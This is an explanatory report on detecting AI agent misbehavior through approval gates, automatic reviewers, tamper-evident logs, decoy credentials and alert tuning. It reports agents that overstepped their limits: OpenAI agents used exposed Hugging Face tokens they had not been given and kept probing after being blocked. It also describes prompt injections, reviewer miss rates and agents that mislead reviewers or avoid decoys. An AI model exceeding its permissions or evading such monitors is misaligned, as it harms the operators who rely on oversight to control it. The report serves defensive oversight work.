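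For comparison, Jing told three models to require approval before any dangerous action and then had them judge requests themselves. They let through 90 to 100 percent of disguised harmful requests. The comparison is unfair because Jing counted asking for confirmation as letting a request through, even though the instructions told the models to ask. The models' inconsistency is a better argument for a separate gate. When a model judged the same case five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 49 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the model.

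The experiments used one Windows machine, and Jing did not test agents that collude or that persuade a person to approve something harmful.

### Approval fatigue

An approval protects a company only if the approver reads the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who get many requests stop paying attention to them. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not prove that people are careless.

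Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work with the agent on coding tasks. During each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of such commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

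The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so engineers protecting a live system may do better, but even if they did several times better, they would still miss many dangerous commands. Many users also turn off permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62 percent of users have at some point used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.

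Companies can respond by asking people fewer and better questions. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Users probably reject some plans as a matter of taste, but the higher rate at least suggests that they read them. A sandbox also removes the need to ask about many routine actions, since the agent can do little damage inside it. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

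Approval fatigue is also a problem for detection. A request that nobody reads carefully is still logged, but when there are hundreds of routine requests a day, a dangerous one is also hard to find in the log.

### Automatic reviewers

AI companies increasingly have a second model handle routine approvals. OpenAI released such a reviewer for Codex, its coding agent, in April 2026. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes it as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The agent's sandbox stays the same, but when the agent asks to act outside it, the reviewer decides instead of the user. The reviewer considers what the user wanted, the company's security policy and the likely effect of the action. *Running Codex safely*, also from OpenAI, adds that the reviewer can approve even high-risk actions if the user has sufficiently authorized them.

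*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The agents took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox and asked for permission for the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, so people had to step in only three times instead of 720.

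This helps make misbehavior easier to notice, because a security team can read seven denials but is unlikely to read 720 requests carefully. The main danger is a harmful request among the 713 approvals. In tests on artificial cases, the reviewer caught 90.3 percent of actions in which an overeager agent went too far, for example by weakening security settings. It caught 99.3 percent of prompt injections that tried to run outside code or send data out, but about 90 percent when the test also included deletions and data tampering.

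Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer offers no guarantees. Their testers found cases where an agent could mislead it, and the reviewer does not monitor what happens inside the sandbox. They do not recommend it as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

After the July incident, OpenAI ran its own preliminary test and found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions involved. The company gives no detection rate or count of false alarms.

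The test also cannot show how the agents would have responded to a denial or whether staff would have stopped them, because the reviewer was not running during the evaluations. Even in normal use, the reviewer checks only actions that need extra permission. The July agents already had access to the package server, so a live reviewer might have missed their early messages there unless OpenAI had required permission for that kind of use.

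Anthropic's equivalent for Claude Code, called auto mode, reviews tool calls and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic made it the default for several subscription plans in August 2026. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 commands that a person had approved, while people stopped only six that it had allowed. Inside Anthropic, it once stopped an agent that was supposed to set up read-only access to billing but chose a role with full administrative control. The permission system could have recorded that choice as an ordinary grant, but auto mode's reviewer compared it with the task.

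Other tests are less favorable or harder to interpret. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and auto mode still missed 7 percent of them after Anthropic had improved it. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests in which auto mode missed 81 percent of risky actions, partly because some of them never reached the reviewer. Auto mode probably did worse here than in the test where it caught 89 percent because the danger was less obvious. People would also find ambiguous cases harder, but Machine Heart gives no human score for comparison.

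Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs. No attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but hardly any succeeded without auto mode either, so we can't learn much about the reviewer from that result. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative, because attacks succeeded 19 percent of the time when Codex had full access and 6 percent with its automatic reviewer. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

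An automatic reviewer seems better than a tired person at catching obvious dangers, but most of the evidence comes from companies testing their own products. It makes sense to let the reviewer handle routine requests, send its denials to a person, and require human approval for the few steps that could cause serious harm.

### Identifying who acted and on whose behalf

Reviewers and investigators need to know which agent made a request, and they could not determine that from the credential that OpenAI's agents shared. Each agent needs its own identity, preferably a new one for each run, so that a company can trace and revoke one agent's access without stopping the rest.

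The log should show who authorized an action as well as which agent took it, because agents act for other people and often use other agents. Surapani and colleagues describe a chain that runs from a human user to the company that deploys the agent, then to the main agent, any sub-agents and finally the tool. They argue that a valid credential doesn't prove that the right person authorized a particular action. If a support manager asks an agent to clear a backlog and a sub-agent then refunds $4,000, the log should show whether the manager's instruction covered that refund. The chain can also branch and merge, so the log has to record each handover.

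Drawing on the fields that Jing and Shah and Kathrotia recommend, an entry for a $40 refund might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time and place in the log | July 3, 14:03:22 UTC, entry 5,812 |
| Who acted | Refund helper 3 |
| Chain of delegation | Support manager → support agent 17 → refund helper 3 |
| Action and arguments | Refund $40 to the original card for order 9921 |
| Decision | Allowed under the refund rule, approval 331, first use |
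| Result | The payment service confirmed the refund |
| Information used | Order record and customer's message, with a hash of each |
| Link to the log | Hash of the previous entry |

An investigator needs the arguments to tell a $4,000 refund from a $40 one, and the result to tell an attempted payment from a completed one. The count of uses shows whether an approval was reused, and the information the agent relied on can show whether a stranger's message led to the action.

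These details matter because it is often hard to tell from ordinary logs what went wrong. Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark of failures in groups of agents, on which the best of three early methods identified the responsible step only 14.2 percent of the time.

The software around the model should write the log entries, since the model's own account of what it read or why it acted may be wrong. A detailed log is also a valuable collection of private data, so Shah and Kathrotia suggest replacing fixed identifiers with hashes that require a secret key to compute, and keeping the full text in a separate store that is restricted or encrypted.

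### Protecting the log

The agent should have no permission to change or delete log entries. NIST's catalog treats this as a separate control and, under separation of duties, adds that the people who manage access should not also manage the audit system. Likewise, an agent that administers accounts should have no rights over the log that records its changes to them.

A hash chain helps to reveal changes if someone gets into the log anyway. Each entry carries a hash computed from its own content and the hash of the entry before it:

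*h*<sub>*i*</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ‖ *r*<sub>*i*</sub>),

where *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is the content of entry *i*, *H* is the hash function and ‖ means that the two pieces are joined together. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A toy version is easier to follow. Multiply the previous code by 7, add the refund in dollars and keep the last two digits, starting from a code of 0.

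| Entry | Original refund | Original code | Refund after tampering | Correct code after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | 40 | $40 | 40 |
| 2 | $15 | 95 | $95 | 75 |
| 3 | $60 | 25 | $60 | 85 |

If someone changes the second refund to $95 and nothing else, a checker calculates a code of 75 for that entry but finds a code of 95 in the log. Replacing that code with 75 moves the mismatch to the third entry, whose code should now be 85. The forger has to recompute every later code to hide the change within the log.

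But anyone who can write to the whole log can do that, because the hash function is public and requires no secret. The forged chain ending in 85 is as consistent as the original ending in 25. An unsigned hash chain therefore shows only that the entries fit together, not who wrote them or whether they are the originals.

A digital signature fills much of this gap. The logging service signs each hash with a private key that the agent cannot reach, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. A forger without the private key can still change entries but cannot produce valid signatures for them. A signature shows only that someone holding the key signed, so if every agent used the same key, the company could not tell which agent had signed, as with the shared credential.

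Signatures alone don't reveal that someone has removed the most recent entries, because the shortened chain is still valid. The company can guard against this by regularly sending the latest hash and the number of entries to a separate system. Copies kept by an outside party also offer some protection against the log's operator, a threat that Shah and Kathrotia leave outside their design.

No chain or signature can reveal an action that nobody logged. Jing's log was complete when one process wrote to it at a time, but it lost about 10 percent of records with two simultaneous writers and 31 percent with eight. A lock that made the writers take turns eliminated the loss, but each write then took about 4.5 times as long. The software also left gaps by silently skipping damaged entries. A company can look for such gaps by comparing the agent's log with the records of the services the agent used.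 For example, a refund in the payment company's records with no matching log entry would show that the log is incomplete.

### How many organizations can audit their agents

In Illumio's 2026 survey, 49 percent of organizations could see and audit every action their AI agents took. When asked a more general question, 84 percent had claimed visibility into how AI systems access their data and systems (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*). Seventy percent let AI make decisions that would have required human approval a year earlier.

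A November survey by another security vendor, Palo Alto Networks, had similar findings. Its main result was that 40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions (Pogorelec, 2026). Both companies sell products that could benefit from concern about these gaps. The surveys also rely on what organizations believe about their own logs, and those beliefs can be wrong. A company with Jing's original log could have tested it with one agent, found every action recorded and truthfully reported full coverage, then lost almost a third of the records when eight agents ran at once.

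## Tripwires and decoys

A complete log of an agent's work consists mostly of ordinary actions, and someone still has to find the few that matter. Tripwires make some of them easy to find. A tripwire is something a defender plants that legitimate work has no reason to touch, so that touching it raises an alert. For example, the software company could leave a fake deployment key in a file that its coding agent can read. The key grants no access, and no engineer or program uses it, so the deployment server can raise an alert whenever it receives the key, without judging whether the request looks odd.

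A decoy is a step the company adds that is rare from the start, so its alerts don't rely on a harmful step being rare. But it can't detect harm that an agent causes without using the decoy.

### Honeytokens and honeywords

Security specialists call a tripwire made of fake data a honeytoken, after honeypots, which are decoy computers. Augusto Paes de Barros coined the word in 2003, and Spitzner shared it with a mailing list of honeypot specialists that February in *HoneyTokens* (2003).

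In a longer paper that Symantec (2003) published, Spitzner described a hospital that has trouble telling which lookups are improper because it has hundreds of authorized users and perhaps millions of patient records. The hospital adds a record for a fictitious patient named John F. Kennedy. Nobody has a medical reason to open it, so an employee who opens it is probably snooping. The hospital doesn't need a model of normal behavior, and the fake record costs almost nothing.

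Spitzner also suggested planting an email with a different fake login in each senior manager's inbox. If someone tries one of the logins, the company learns whose mail the intruder has read. The same approach could help with agents that share a real credential, because each agent's environment could contain a different fake one.

Spitzner did not treat an alert as proof of wrongdoing. The person who opened the file might be a "confused employee", so investigators would have to establish intent by other means.

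A decade later, Juels and Rivest (2013), in *Honeywords*, applied the idea to stolen passwords and calculated how well it should work. A login system normally stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A thief who copies the file can still recover many passwords by hashing one guess after another until something matches. Juels and Rivest proposed adding fake passwords, called honeywords, to every account:

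1. When a user sets a password, the system invents 19 honeywords and stores the hashes of all 20 in random order.
2. A separate server, the honeychecker, stores only the position of the real password, say 13.
3. At login, the system hashes what the user typed. If the result matches none of the 20, it treats the attempt as an ordinary mistake.
4. If the hash at position 13 matches, the login succeeds. If the hash at position 7 matches, someone has typed a honeyword, and the honeychecker raises an alarm.

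In the ideal case, every honeyword looks as plausible as the real password, so a thief who has recovered all 20 passwords for an account has a 1 in 20 chance of choosing the real one and sets off the alarm 95 percent of the time. Juels and Rivest thought that even a 25 percent chance of an alarm could be enough to detect someone exploiting the file on a large scale. With that chance on each account, a thief who tried ten accounts would avoid every alarm only about 6 percent of the time (0.75 to the tenth power).

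The design also divides authority between the login system, which has no record of which password is real, and the honeychecker, which holds no passwords. A thief who breaks into only one of them can't log in without risking an alarm.

Honeywords can still cause false alarms if a user mistypes a password and accidentally enters a honeyword. Juels and Rivest looked for ways to make this unlikely. For example, if passwords end in three digits, the system can choose honeywords whose endings differ from the real one by a multiple of 13. Mistyping one digit or swapping two neighboring digits then can't produce a honeyword.

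### Decoy credentials, tools and services

Decoys for AI agents take several forms, which differ in what the agent has to do to raise an alert.

| Kind | Example for the coding agent | What raises the alert | Why an honest agent might touch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy credential | A fake deployment key in a settings file | Someone tries to use the key | It looks like the key that the task requires |
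| Decoy tool | A tool for exporting all customer data that only returns an error | The agent calls the tool | The name suggests a shortcut |
| Decoy service | A fake server on the internal network | Someone tries to log in | The agent is finding out which servers it can use |

The Kennedy record raises an alert when someone reads it, but a honeyword raises one only when someone tries to use it. This difference matters more for agents than for people, because an agent looking for a function's name may search every file in a repository and read a fake key along the way. If the company sets the alert to go off only when someone uses the key, it avoids that false alarm but gets its warning later.

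Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, give a simple formula for how often decoy credentials should work. If the text available to an agent contains *m* real credentials and *k* decoys, and an attacker gets the agent to leak one of them at random, the chance of an alert is

*k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − β),

where β is the chance that the detector misses a leaked decoy. One real password among 19 honeywords gives 19/20, or 95 percent, if the detector never misses. With four real credentials, four decoys and a 10 percent miss rate, the chance is only 45 percent. Chauhan and Revankar present the formula as a modeling assumption, since the choice may not be random.

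One prototype stores the real credentials separately, for the software that runs the agent's tools, and puts only decoys in the text the model sees. The model never needs to handle a credential itself to do legitimate work, so a credential in its output is a sign that something has gone wrong.

### Decoys beside a real weakness

Even a convincing decoy raises no alert if the agent finds what it needs somewhere else. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested this with a mock online service that held protected records. A debugging page on the service exposed a working key. Ghifiardi placed decoys elsewhere on the service, including a backup file with a fake key, and told an AI agent to export the records.

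The agent ran on a small model with 9.7 billion parameters. It had one run with fixed decoys and one with decoys that responded to its requests. Both times, it found the real key, exported the records within about a minute and never touched a decoy. In a third run, without decoys, it also found the key but kept requesting the wrong address until its time ran out. These runs show that an agent may have no reason to explore once it has a way to reach its goal, but single runs can't show how often agents miss decoys.

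Ghifiardi then moved the decoy to where the real key had been. A second experiment compared three versions of the service in 60 sessions, using an even smaller model with 4 billion parameters.

| Version of the service | Sessions in which the agent exported the records | Sessions in which the service cut off the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging page exposes the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened: debugging page removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
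| Hardened, with a fake key on the debugging page | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

All the prevention that Ghifiardi could measure came from removing the weakness, while the decoy helped with detection. In 19 sessions, the agent tried the fake key, and the service blocked that agent for 15 minutes without affecting anyone else. In the remaining session, the agent tried a credential that the service did not recognize, exported nothing and ran out of turns.

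The decoy might be more useful in a real system. The mock service had only one weakness, so an agent that failed there had nothing else to find. In a company's network, a blocked agent can keep looking for other weaknesses, as OpenAI's agents did after July 5, so cutting it off early could prevent harm. However, the hardened service would also refuse an export request without a valid key. An alert on those refusals might have exposed many of the same agents without a decoy, but Ghifiardi did not test such an alert.

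The 19 out of 20 result probably overstates how often an agent would find a decoy unaided, because the instructions told the agent where to look. In practice, the company has to choose where to put a decoy, and an attack graph can help it find points that many routes share. A hole the company has just closed is also a good place for one.

### How fast an alert can cut off an agent

Ghifiardi also measured how quickly an attacker loses access after touching a decoy. The test ran on Google's cloud with OpenCanary, a free program that imitates a real service and reports login attempts. The simulated attacker held a valid key, so only the alert could stop it from exporting records. It tried to log in to the decoy, OpenCanary reported the attempt, and the service refused the attacker's next export request within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login. A separate legitimate client completed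 all 100 of its requests.

OpenAI needed hours to act on its alert of July 19, compared with 303 milliseconds for Ghifiardi's system, but much of that gap comes from the difference between the tasks. Ghifiardi's system only had to block one known client under a fixed rule, while OpenAI's staff had to work out what was happening. The 303 milliseconds is also a single observation from a scripted test with little other traffic. An earlier version took at most 266 milliseconds, also in a single observation.

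In a last set of trials, several attacking agents and one legitimate agent used the service at the same time. In one trial, three of the five attackers took the fake key and lost access 39 to 59 seconds after receiving it. Nearly all of that time passed before they tried the key, since the cutoff was immediate. The other agents kept their access. The decoy was only part of the reason no records left the service, because all 90 export requests in that trial went to an address that did not exist.

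In another trial, the legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it visited the debugging page, used the fake key it found there instead, and lost its access. In the trial with the three captured attackers, the legitimate agent saw the fake key but did not use it.

All these results come from one mock service and two small models that run on a personal computer. Larger models may be better at finding decoys, avoiding them, or following instructions to use their own key.

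### Decoy tools and parameter checks

Decoys can also reveal that an outsider has hijacked a company's own agent. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) proposed honeytokens designed for AI agents that attack a network. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) instead placed decoys among the protected agent's tools, so that the agent might call one if it followed injected instructions.

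AgentShield checks every tool call in three ways. It looks for calls to three decoy tools, whose names are so plainly malicious that an honest agent should never choose them. It looks for any of five fake credentials in the values the agent passes to a tool. It also compares account numbers, email addresses and web addresses with a list of approved ones. The checks take less than 50 milliseconds per call and don't need a second model.

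Rassul and Rashid ran 128 prompt injection attacks in each of AgentDojo's four simulated environments, or 512 runs per model.

| Model | Attacks that raised an alert | Alerts from parameter checks | Alerts from decoy tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.6% | 120 | 15 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.5% | 127 | 59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.8% | 105 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25.8% | 106 | 8 |

The overall rates are low mainly because the models ignored most injected instructions. An agent that ignores an attack makes no suspicious call, so AgentShield has nothing to detect. Rassul and Rashid therefore emphasize the attacks that the agent obeyed. AgentShield raised an alert on 117 of these 129 attacks (90.7 percent) with GPT-4o-mini and on all 125 with GPT-5-mini.

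These counts are hard to reconcile with another part of the paper, which reports that the attack success rate without AgentShield was 10 percent for GPT-4o-mini, or about 51 of 512 runs, and zero for GPT-5-mini. Rassul and Rashid may have used a looser definition of success when they calculated the detection rates, for example by counting attacks that the agent began to carry out. Until someone clears this up, the 100 percent figure is weak evidence.

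AgentShield's parameter checks also fired more often than its decoy tools, 458 times compared with 82 across the four models. Parameter checks are the same kind of control as the argument rules in a policy gate. The fake credentials never fired in the standard tests because AgentDojo's agents don't browse the files that would contain them, but they caught some attacks in separate tests of credential theft. AgentShield is therefore better evidence for approved lists than for decoys, although the decoy tools added a useful signal on GPT-5-mini.

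AgentShield raised no false alarms in 485 normal runs, five of each of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. Rassul and Rashid ran this test only with GPT-4o-mini. Repeating a task also reveals less than trying a new one, so the result mostly shows that those 97 tasks don't trigger false alarms. A company with an incomplete list of approved addresses would get a false alarm whenever an agent wrote to a new customer. Shavit's argument rules flagged many of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks.

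Rassul and Rashid also tested attacks written by people who knew how AgentShield worked. None succeeded undetected on the two commercial models, but 7 of the 41 successful attacks on the other two models went undetected. Like other checks on individual calls, AgentShield can't detect misuse that involves only approved tools and values.

### How readily AI models take bait

Kahlhofer and colleagues developed a questionnaire that measures how tempting decoys are without building a network for each test. Participants see items such as file listings and web server logs, and mark what they would attack and what they suspect is a trap. In *Honeyquest* (2024), 47 people, most of them professionals, fell for the traps about 37 percent of the time. The decoys also distracted them, making them about 22 percent less likely to find a real weakness.

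Prinos, Brush and Denton, of the security company Horizon3.ai, gave 174 such items to 21 AI models in *Honeyquest for LLMs* (2026). According to *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), the company's own summary of the study, the models took the bait 78.5 percent of the time. The rates for individual models ranged from 61 to 92 percent, and even the lowest was well above the human average. Fake passwords and keys were especially effective, and models took obvious ones 83 to 100 percent of the time.

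When a model identified a trap in its written reasoning, it still marked that trap for attack 73 percent of the time. Across all the models, noticing traps was almost unrelated to avoiding them. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned traps in 98 percent of its reasoning and fell for 73 percent of the traps, while Llama 4 Maverick mentioned them in 10 percent and fell for 68 percent.

Horizon3.ai concludes that decoys work better for detecting AI attackers than for detecting human experts. But the models also identified real weaknesses more often than people did, 77.6 percent of the time compared with 44 percent, so they may have marked more of everything. A model that marks nearly every promising line will mark most of the real weaknesses and most of the traps, whether or not it is easy to fool. That would also explain why the decoys did not distract the models from real weaknesses. The reason may not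 matter for detection, since an agent that tries everything will also set off the tripwire.

Marking a line on a questionnaire takes little effort, however. The security blogger hrbrmstr (2026), in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, points out that each model answered in a single turn, without tools or memory. An agent works in steps and may stop when it has what it needs. Ghifiardi's first agent stopped at that point, which could be why it touched no decoys even though the models in the questionnaire took most of them.

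hrbrmstr also describes a conflicting result from Tracebit, a company that sells decoys. When Tracebit warned attacking agents that decoys might be present, their success rate fell sharply. Prinos and colleagues could not say whether the difference came from the test environment, the instructions or the decoys themselves. If Tracebit's result holds up, announcing that a network contains decoys could deter some agents, though it might also mean fewer alerts.

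Some agents recognize decoys and avoid them, as *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes, so a lack of alerts is not evidence that an agent is behaving well.

### False alarms from honest agents

Decoys can raise false alarms, although their advocates often claim that this is impossible by definition. *PHANTOM* (Weinberg, 2026), for example, calls any interaction with a genuine decoy "an unambiguous policy violation". Spitzner's confused employee shows that this claim is too strong even for people, and it is less plausible for agents, which read a great deal and often try whatever seems useful.

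OpenAI's agents have used credentials they found during ordinary work as well as in hacking exercises. OpenAI reports that on May 13, an agent on a training task could not find a protein database file it needed, so it used a Hugging Face user's publicly exposed token to look for the file. Two weeks later, agents in an unrelated workload found six more exposed tokens and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face. If any of those tokens had been a decoy, using it would have raised an alert.

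That alert would have been false if responders took it to mean that an outsider had broken in or that the agents intended harm. It would have been accurate as a sign that the agents had exceeded their permissions, because nobody had given them those tokens. Ghifiardi's legitimate agent is a harder case, because it was entitled to the records and its only mistake was choosing the wrong key. Its operator would probably want to know about the mistake but would not want to lose the agent for long.

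An alert on the use of a decoy credential is therefore strong evidence that an agent has done something it shouldn't, but much weaker evidence of why. An alert on reading a decoy is less informative, because honest agents read so much. Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of a decoy as a strong but inconclusive signal and choosing a narrow, easily reversed response, such as the 15-minute block.

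The available studies do not show how often honest agents would touch decoys in everyday work. AgentShield had no false alarms, but its decoy tools had openly malicious names and its fake credentials were in places where the agents never looked. In Ghifiardi's trials, the bait looked useful and was easy to find, and of the two legitimate agents known to have seen it, one used it. Because real misconduct is rare, even a low rate of false alarms could matter to a company whose agents take millions of actions.

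A convincing decoy can also cause false alarms. Weinberg's system matches fake credentials to a company's own service names and software so that they look real. Weinberg reports that all of them passed as genuine under "human acceptance", but a formula produced that result and no human judged them. If the credentials are as convincing as Weinberg hopes, an honest agent that lacks a credential it needs may try one. A decoy tool with an obviously malicious name carries less of this risk, but it will catch only agents that are already willing to do something plainly wrong. The results from Horizon3.ai suggest that many AI attackers would take obvious bait, which favors decoys that no honest agent could mistake for part of its job.

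Better training could also reduce false alarms. OpenAI is building training environments that teach its models to stay within their task and permissions even after they find exposed credentials. If this works, honest agents will touch decoy credentials less often, so an alert will be more likely to indicate real misbehavior.

OpenAI added its own tripwires after the July incident and also recommends them to others. *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach* (Cox, 2026), a post on Tracebit's blog, reports that OpenAI told a security conference in August that honeytokens could slow attacking agents by making them unsure whether a credential was safe to use. The evidence for that effect is mixed, since Tracebit's warnings held agents back but the decoys in Horizon3.ai's questionnaire did not distract the models. Ghifiardi's results support using decoys for detection, provided the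 company also fixes the weaknesses it knows about.

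## From recorded event to alert to stopping the agent

Touching a decoy raises an alert by design. Most other signs of misbehavior look like ordinary log entries, and a company has to pick them out, judge them and stop the agent before the harm happens. Suppose the coding agent, whose job never includes deployment, asks for the deployment credential at two in the morning. The request has to pass through five stages before anyone stops the agent, and at each stage the company can lose time or miss the event altogether.

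| Stage | What should happen | What causes delay | How the event gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | The record of the request reaches the central log | The server sends its records in batches | The server doesn't log such requests, or logs them under a shared identity |
| Detection rule | A program compares the record with its rules | The program runs once an hour | No rule covers the request |
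| Alert | The on-call engineer gets a page | The alert waits in a queue until morning | The system gives the alert too low a priority |
| Human judgment | The engineer decides whether the agent is misbehaving | The engineer has to find out what the agent was doing | The engineer takes it for a false alarm |
| Shutdown | The engineer pauses the agent and revokes its credentials | The engineer needs someone else's permission | Another credential still works |

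A response is timely if *t* + *d* is less than *T*, where *d* is the sum of the delays at all five stages. If each stage passes on 90 percent of the harmful events it receives, the company stops only 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59 percent, of all harmful events.

Losses at collection are the hardest to notice, because no later stage can recover a missing record. A rule about coding agents is useless if the log doesn't show which entries came from them. In a survey for the identity company Aembit, 68 percent of organizations could not clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's, according to ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents*.

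The user's instructions can also get lost on long tasks, when the software around an agent summarizes earlier parts of the conversation to save space. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which the summaries kept an average of only 17 percent of the user's constraints. If a summary omits the user's ban on changing the billing files, a monitor that reads only the summary can't recognize a breach. Copying the constraints into a separate list preserved most of them.

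### How many alerts are true

The base rate is the share of all events that are harmful. When it is very low, even an accurate detection rule produces mostly false alarms, as Axelsson showed for computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000).

Let *H* be a harmful event, *L* a legitimate one and *A* an alert. *P*(*A* | *H*) is the detection rate, the chance that a harmful event raises an alert. *P*(*A* | *L*) is the false-alarm rate, the chance that a legitimate event does. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that an alert is true is

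*P*(*H* | *A*) = *P*(*H*) × *P*(*A* | *H*) / [*P*(*H*) × *P*(*A* | *H*) + *P*(*L*) × *P*(*A* | *L*)].

The share of alerts that are true is the number of true alerts divided by the number of all alerts. Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls a day, of which ten are harmful. The detector catches 99 percent of harmful calls and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of legitimate ones. It produces about 10 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones a day, so only about 1 percent of alerts are true. If each alert takes five minutes to check, the company needs more than ten people working full shifts.

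| False-alarm rate | True alerts per day | False alerts per day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 10 | 50% |

For half the alerts to be true, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about 0.001 percent, or one legitimate call in 100,000. Raising the detection rate hardly helps, because even a detector that caught all misbehavior would produce 1,000 false alerts for every 10 true ones if its false-alarm rate were 0.1 percent.

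Axelsson's example was a small installation with a couple of dozen users, and a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting ten records. If the detector never missed an intrusion and had a false-alarm rate of 0.001 percent, two thirds of its alerts would be true. With a more realistic detection rate of 70 percent, 58 percent would be. Axelsson also grouped the records into events of ten, so at this false-alarm rate the security officer would see only about one false alarm a day.

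A single person could easily check that many. But Axelsson expected people to start ignoring even a small number of alerts if most were false. No one had yet run experiments on this in computer security, so Axelsson relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most operators would have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings were false.

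Since then, language models have taken over some of this checking, as at Hugging Face. Suppose a model reads the 1,010 daily alerts, discards 99 percent of the false ones and keeps 95 percent of the true ones. People would then see about nine true alerts and ten false ones a day, which is manageable. But this assumes that the model's mistakes are independent of the first detector's. The model may well misjudge the same events the detector did, and it can also discard the one alert that mattered.

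### Why narrow permissions help

A false-alarm rate of 0.001 percent seems unattainable for a program that judges whether each of a million varied actions looks suspicious. It is much more realistic for a rule that watches for one event, because the rule's false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate calls that include that event.

Suppose all ten harmful calls are requests for the deployment credential. If the company's agents also legitimately deploy software 1,000 times a day, an alert on every request gives ten true alerts and 1,000 false ones. If the company moves deployment to a separate release service, agents might still request the credential by mistake ten times a day, so the same rule gives ten true alerts and ten false ones. The company has cut false alarms a hundredfold without changing the detector, and it can also refuse the requests.

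An agent might repeat a refused request two hundred times by mistake. The company can group these requests into one alert per agent, much as Axelsson grouped log records, so that a single mistake doesn't fill the queue.

Narrowing an agent's permissions improves alerts only for harm that requires an unusual event. A coding agent edits code all day, so a harmful edit is still one among thousands, no matter which other permissions the company removes.

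### Fixed rules, learned profiles and sequence rules

Fixed rules specify in advance which events should raise an alert, such as any request by a coding agent for the deployment credential. They are fast, and a responder can see immediately why one fired. A rule based on permissions lists what the agent may do and flags everything else, so it can catch a new kind of misbehavior as long as it involves a forbidden step. Axelsson's main criticism of fixed rules, that they have trouble detecting new kinds of intrusion, applies to rules that list known attacks.

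A learned profile is a statistical description of an agent's normal behavior, and the detector flags departures from it. Axelsson thought this approach was promising for catching people who abuse legitimate privileges in ways that are hard to write as a rule. For example, the detector might flag a support agent that reads 900 customer records in an hour when it usually reads 20.

Profiles probably suit agents less well than they suit people. An agent may fix a spelling mistake and rewrite a database on the same day, and a new version of its model can suddenly change its behavior. Either could cause many false alarms. A profile also treats as normal anything that happened during the period it learned from. OpenAI's agents were leaving notes on the package server from May, so a profile learned from June's traffic could have treated the message board as normal use.

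Sequence rules check several events together, so they can detect harm caused by a series of steps that were each authorized. But agents' existing logs often lack the times and approvals these rules need.

Shah and Kathrotia tested logs that record tool calls and also what passes between an agent's working text, its stored memory and the systems it acts on. In 240 multi-step runs with deliberately introduced faults, these logs exposed violations that logs of tool calls alone missed. The checks that needed no language model took microseconds. The results are evidence that fuller logs make sequence rules more useful, although the researchers built the system and chose the faults themselves.

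Such rules may be far from an acceptable false-alarm rate. Shavit replayed AgentDojo logs to compare a list of permitted tools with stricter plans. The list flagged 16 percent of legitimate tasks, while the full audit, which also checked arguments and the order of steps, flagged 40 percent. If the million daily tool calls came from 20,000 runs of 50 calls each, those rates would mean about 3,200 and 8,000 false alerts a day. A language model wrote those plans separately for each request, and a company's own stable rules might do much better.

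A clean test on a few hundred tasks also can't show that a rule's false-alarm rate is low enough. AgentShield had no false alarms in 485 normal runs, but even if those runs had been independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6 percent. At 20,000 runs a day, that rate would produce more than 100 false alerts daily. To show with similar confidence that a rule's false-alarm rate is below 0.001 percent, a company would need about 300,000 legitimate events without a false alarm. Ordinary logs contain that many, so a company can test a new rule on past work before letting it page anyone.

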